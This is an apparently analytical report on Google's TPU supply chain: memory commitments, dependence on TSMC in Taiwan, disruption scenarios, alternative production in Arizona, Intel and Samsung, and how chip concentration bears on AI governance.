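Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $811 billion of purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at the end of June 2026, according to a quarterly filing reported in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). That was nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier. By late October, Alphabet's next filing had put its commitments at $1.08 trillion, some of them running past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

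Alphabet's $811 billion in contracted future spending shows that it has committed itself to a very large expansion, but not that it has secured the HBM to carry it out. The headline *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) presents the sum as part of a rush to secure hardware and memory, but it also covers data centres, electricity, inventory and content licences, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. About $200.7 billion of it was short-term. The reported categories do not list memory separately, and the total is 23 times the entire HBM market of 2025.

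Some of the hardware will go into customers' own data centres under a limited number of agreements (Alphabet, 2026). Alphabet began to record revenue from these agreements in the second quarter and expects to record most of it in 2027. Google therefore has to obtain memory for these systems while it expands its own data centres.

### Using less memory

Google is also trying to do more with each gigabyte of memory. Its TurboQuant method compresses the KV cache, a model's record of earlier text, from 32 bits per value to 3. Google reports that this cuts the memory the cache needs sixfold, with no loss of accuracy. TrendForce points out that the method does not shrink the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or reduce the HBM needed for training.

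Suppose an 8i holds 200 GB of weights and 88 GB of cache. A sixfold reduction in the cache would leave about 15 GB of it and lower total memory use by only about 25%. The saving would be larger on chips that hold mostly cache. Google could use the freed space to serve more users or process longer texts on the same chip. TrendForce also notes that cheaper computing could increase the use of AI, which would offset some of the memory savings.

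The 8i also has 384 MB of fast memory on the processor itself, three times as much as before, so it fetches data from HBM less often. This mainly saves time and energy. It does little to reduce how much HBM the chip needs, because the on-chip memory is only about 0.1% as large as the HBM.

Google has also begun to remove DDR4, an older type of DRAM, from retired servers and connect it to new AI servers through special interfaces, according to XenoSpectrum's Japanese report *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026). Google has not said how much DDR4 it reuses or where it is used, and there is no confirmation that any of it replaces HBM on TPUs. DDR4 is far too slow to replace HBM, but reusing it could reduce the amount of new server memory Google has to buy.

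## What would happen to TPU supply if Taiwan's factories stopped, and what can be made elsewhere?

TSMC makes all of its N3 wafers in Taiwan and does its CoWoS packaging there, so a recent TPU's processor dies are normally joined to their memory before they leave the island. Memory production is more spread out, but is centred in South Korea.

| Production step | Main locations today | If Taiwan's factories stopped |
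|---|---|---|
| N3 processor dies | Tainan, Taiwan | Output ends |
| CoWoS packaging | Several sites in Taiwan | Output ends |
| HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | Output could continue |
| HBM from Micron | Japan and Taiwan | Output falls sharply |

Packaging may also be concentrated within Taiwan. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* forecasts that a single site, a converted display factory called AP8, will exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. That would be 36–44% of the capacity Epoch AI projects for the end of the year. Borecraft is a small blog, so its forecast is only a rough indication.

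Newer generations of HBM will probably depend more on Taiwan. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, listed HBM base dies, the logic dies at the bottom of the stacks, among the products that use N3. A memory maker that buys its base dies from TSMC couldn't finish those stacks during a stoppage. TPU supply also depends on South Korea, where a war or disaster would leave TSMC with working processors but too little memory to package with them.

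### The first weeks and the first year

If every factory in Taiwan stopped on the same day, TPU deliveries to Google would shrink over a few weeks and then almost end. With eight weeks between packaging and shipment, and Broadcom's third-quarter rate of about 62,000 TPUs a week, around 490,000 TPUs would be in packaging, assembly or testing. Google would receive those that had already left Taiwan, and perhaps some packages that could be tested in another country.

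If only the wafer factories stopped, the shortage would take longer to reach Google. TSMC could keep packaging the wafers it had already finished, which would last about ten weeks and supply roughly 600,000 TPUs. If only packaging stopped, TSMC could store finished dies and package them later, but its packaging capacity would limit how fast it could catch up.

Installed TPUs would keep running because they need electricity and maintenance but nothing more from TSMC. If 5% failed each year without replacement, Google would still have 95% after one year and about 90% after two. Gemini and Claude would stay available, but computing would become scarcer and more expensive as demand grew.

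The greater loss would be in growth. If production stopped for all of 2027, GF Securities' forecasts imply that Google and its customers would end that year with 7.35 million of the 16.19 million chips planned since the start of 2025, or 45%. Older TPUs and deliveries already under way would raise the share slightly. The chips lost in 2027 would outnumber those made in the previous two years combined, because output is forecast to nearly double every year.

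Supply would also return slowly. A sudden loss of power can ruin wafers partway through production, and a new N3 wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. Testing and packaging take ten more weeks, so the first TPUs from new wafers would ship about five months after the factories were fully working again.

Google and Anthropic could not avoid the shortage by ordering Nvidia or Amazon chips, because those come from TSMC too. Every buyer would compete for the chips that already existed. Chinese companies could still get AI chips from SMIC, a Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors with older technology. A long stoppage would therefore narrow the American lead in new computing power, even if it also hurt China's economy.

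### Earthquakes, blockade and war

TSMC has so far lost days of production to Taiwan's frequent earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, it had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million). A weaker earthquake in January 2025, of magnitude 6.4, cost it more, about NT$5.3 billion, because it was much nearer to TSMC's factories in Tainan. TSMC has not yet experienced a very strong earthquake directly beneath those factories, and it is now adding two more N3 factories there.

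Energy is a more serious weakness. Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported natural gas and stores less than two weeks' supply. During the Middle East crisis in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough liquefied gas to last through at least May, about six weeks ahead. The company expected no near-term disruption and had several suppliers and emergency stocks of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and other processes.

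A Chinese blockade could cut off gas for much longer. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a blockade for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In *Lights Out?* (2025), they calculated that Taiwan's gas would run out after about ten days, its coal after about seven weeks and its oil after about twenty weeks. Finished chips are light enough to send by air, so shortages of power and materials would probably stop TPU production before a sea blockade stopped deliveries.

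The same researchers had studied an invasion in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most of the 24 games, with heavy losses on all sides. But the fighting left Taiwan without electricity and basic services, so a successful defence would not have kept the factories open. War games depend on their designers' assumptions, so they are better at showing how a conflict might unfold than how likely it is.

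There is less evidence on how likely a stoppage is. In its 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, the US intelligence community judged that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. In a CSIS survey of specialists published in January 2024, only about a quarter of the Americans thought China could carry out an effective invasion, while large majorities thought it could impose a quarantine or a blockade. Neither source gives an annual probability, but even a small one matters for long-term plans. A 2% risk each year, for example, would add up to nearly 10% over five years.

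Bloomberg Economics (2024) estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost about 5%. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk. The estimates cover different effects, and both predate much of the AI build-out, so they may understate the cost of losing AI chips.

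### Does dependence on its chips protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea of a "silicon shield" in a 2001 book. China needs Taiwanese chips, so an attack would damage its economy. The United States and its allies need them too, which gives them a reason to defend Taiwan. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, China's output falls by about 17% in the first year and America's by about 7%, which supports the first part of this argument.

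But chips are only one consideration for China's leaders. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a government that saw unification as vital might accept enormous economic losses. In *Broken Nest* (2021), McKinney and Harris suggested that the United States and Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. Their proposal assumes that the chip losses an invasion would cause anyway might not deter an attack.

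AI processors seem to give Taiwan particularly weak protection against a Chinese attack. US export controls already deny Chinese companies the most advanced ones, so China would lose less from a stoppage than American AI developers would, and could even see that as an advantage. Dependence on Taiwanese chips probably makes an attack more damaging overall, but this deterrent is too uncertain for Google to treat it as a substitute for factories elsewhere.

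### N3 wafers from Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix has made 4 nm-class chips since late 2024. Its second will make N3 chips. 张 reports from the October earnings call that TSMC has moved the start of volume production there forward slightly, to the third quarter of 2027.

The building has been complete since 2025, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). In *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, Chen (2026) expected equipment to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026. Preparing a production line can then take up to a year, according to Nikkei's sources in EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, so the 2027 target leaves little room for delay. Customers must also qualify their designs on the new line, and Google has not said it will make TPUs there.

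TSMC has not published the factory's planned output. Suppose it reaches 20,000 N3 wafers a month and Google gets 17% of them, about the share of TSMC's 2025 output that three million Ironwoods would need:

20,000 × 12 × 17% = 40,800 wafers a year

40,800 wafers × 14 Ironwoods per wafer ≈ 570,000 TPUs a year

That is less than a fifth of the three million TPUs that look plausible for 2026. If the whole factory made only TPUs, it could supply about 3.4 million, but in an emergency Nvidia, Apple, AMD and the US government would all want its wafers too.

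Arizona also receives each manufacturing process years after Taiwan. N3 entered production in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before the Arizona date. N2 followed in late 2025. Arizona's third factory will use N2 and a more advanced process called A16, and GeekRadar gives its target date as the end of the decade. TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan at first because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams there. If Google moves each TPU generation to a newer process, Arizona may be able to make only the older designs.

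### Packaging outside Taiwan

Wafers from Arizona do not yet remove the need for Taiwan. In June 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a report that TSMC had sent the first Arizona-made chips for Apple, Nvidia and AMD to Taiwan for advanced packaging. If Google used the N3 factory without an American packaging line, its dies would also have to go to Taiwan.

TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 but has not announced an opening date, according to GeekRadar. It has also signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor to expand packaging and testing in the United States, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026).

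Amkor has already received more customer commitments than the first phase of its Arizona campus can handle. That phase will have 33,000 square metres of cleanroom. A second phase will add 60,000, but construction won't begin until late 2027 and should finish by the end of 2029. The company has not said how much of the space will go to packages that combine processors with HBM.

Other projects are on a similar schedule. Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026) lists plants from Micron, Amkor, SK Hynix, Samsung, Ibiden and TSMC's partner Xintec. Only Micron gives a start date before 2028, and SK Hynix's project has slipped by a year. Arizona could therefore be producing N3 wafers for months before Amkor can package them.

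Intel may offer a larger alternative. Google has reportedly booked it to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). That would be 20–25% of the 12 to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs that Fubon expects that year. James writes that CoWoS is sold out through 2027 and calls Intel the only credible second source.

Intel's EMIB process places small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies need dense wiring, instead of an interposer beneath all the dies. The newer EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to HBM. Intel does advanced packaging in New Mexico and Malaysia, so TPUs made this way could avoid Taiwan's packaging lines. But Google would have to plan well in advance, because a die's connections must suit its package.

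The reported Intel order is for future production, and neither company has published a volume. SK Hynix was testing how HBM works with EMIB in June 2026, which suggests the suppliers still had technical work to do. Intel would also need processor dies from TSMC, so if Taiwan's factories stopped, its lines would soon have no N3 dies to package except those from Arizona.

Google is also reportedly developing a TPU that avoids CoWoS. Such a chip could ease the packaging shortage, but it would protect Google from a stoppage in Taiwan only if its dies were both made and packaged elsewhere.

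### Samsung as a second foundry

Google has discussed having Samsung make part of a future TPU code-named Icefish, according to TechNews' *消息指台積電持續生產 Google TPU 邏輯核心，三星 2 奈米則代工元件* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. TSMC would keep making the main logic die. Samsung would use its 2 nm process for a supporting part, reportedly the input/output die that moves data on and off the chip. JPMorgan doubts the report.

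Even if the plan goes ahead, it won't give Google a spare source of TPUs. Each Icefish would need working dies from both companies, so a failure at either one could stop production. The main benefit would be that Google's engineers learn to design for Samsung's process, which could help if they later wanted to move a main die there.

Such a move would take a long time. Wei said on TSMC's July call that it takes about five years to learn a foundry's technology, make test chips, prepare capacity and reach volume production. TSMC has an interest in making the switch sound difficult, but engineers would have to redo the physical layout of a chip designed for its N3 process under the new foundry's rules, then test the result.

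| Alternative | What it replaces | Earliest date | Reported size | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's second Arizona factory | N3 dies | Third quarter of 2027 | Not published | Packaging |
| Amkor in Arizona | Packaging and testing | 2028 or later | 93,000 m² of cleanroom after phase two | Dies from TSMC |
| TSMC packaging in Arizona | Packaging | Not announced | Not published | Dies from Arizona or Taiwan |
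| Intel's EMIB | CoWoS | 2028 | More than 3 million TPUs | Dies from TSMC |
| Samsung's 2 nm process | One supporting die | Not confirmed | Not published | Main die from TSMC |

The most useful combination would be N3 dies from Arizona, packaging by Intel or Amkor, and HBM from South Korea. It could produce complete TPUs without Taiwan from about 2028, but the supply of Arizona wafers would limit how many.

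### Most of TSMC's new plants are in Taiwan

TSMC plans to build 13 advanced wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years, according to 张. About 70% of the new plants will be in Taiwan, but this share is only a rough guide to capacity because the plants differ in size and purpose.

TSMC is similarly expanding N3 production both in Taiwan and abroad. It will open one new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. Arizona will get one in the second half of 2027, and Japan will get one in 2028. N3 production will become less concentrated in Taiwan, but output there will keep growing.

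The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* says Arizona is expected to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once all the announced factories are complete. It gives no completion date. In July, Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the latest $100 billion of investment, saying it would depend on the market and customers' needs.

Cost is one reason for caution. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. Customers may have to pay more for wafers from these factories than they would for wafers from Taiwan in normal times.

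### Concentration as a means of governing AI

The concentration that makes TPU supply fragile also makes it easier for governments to control. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Governments can detect large clusters of chips, count the hardware and deny people access to it, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines and memory they require.

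Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control. Governments could learn who has large amounts of computing power, direct it towards chosen purposes, and enforce rules by restricting supply. The American controls on HBM restrict supply in this way, and the small number of suppliers makes this easier.

More ambitious proposals depend on the same concentration, because inspectors could watch a few advanced factories much more easily than thousands of data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments monitor chip production and keep large groups of AI chips in registered facilities. TPUs have been easier to track than most AI chips because Google kept them in its own buildings, but this is becoming less true as Google installs them at customers' sites.

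Moving production abroad could weaken this leverage. More factories and packaging companies would mean more places to inspect and more governments whose cooperation mattered. Countries that wanted to block an agreement and companies that wanted to avoid a restriction would have more possible suppliers.

The planned expansion would probably make chip production only slightly harder to oversee. TSMC still controls production at its Arizona factory, and the location gives the United States more direct authority over it. TSMC is also discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to operate any plant involved. Using Intel and Samsung would add two companies to monitor, both in countries that already cooperate on export controls. TSMC, Intel and Samsung all buy their most advanced lithography machines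 from one Dutch company, ASML.

An independent Chinese supply chain would reduce the leverage much more, and export controls give China a strong reason to build one. Sastry and colleagues also warn that control over computing can threaten privacy and concentrate power among those who exercise it. Those dangers would remain even if every advanced chip came from a single factory.
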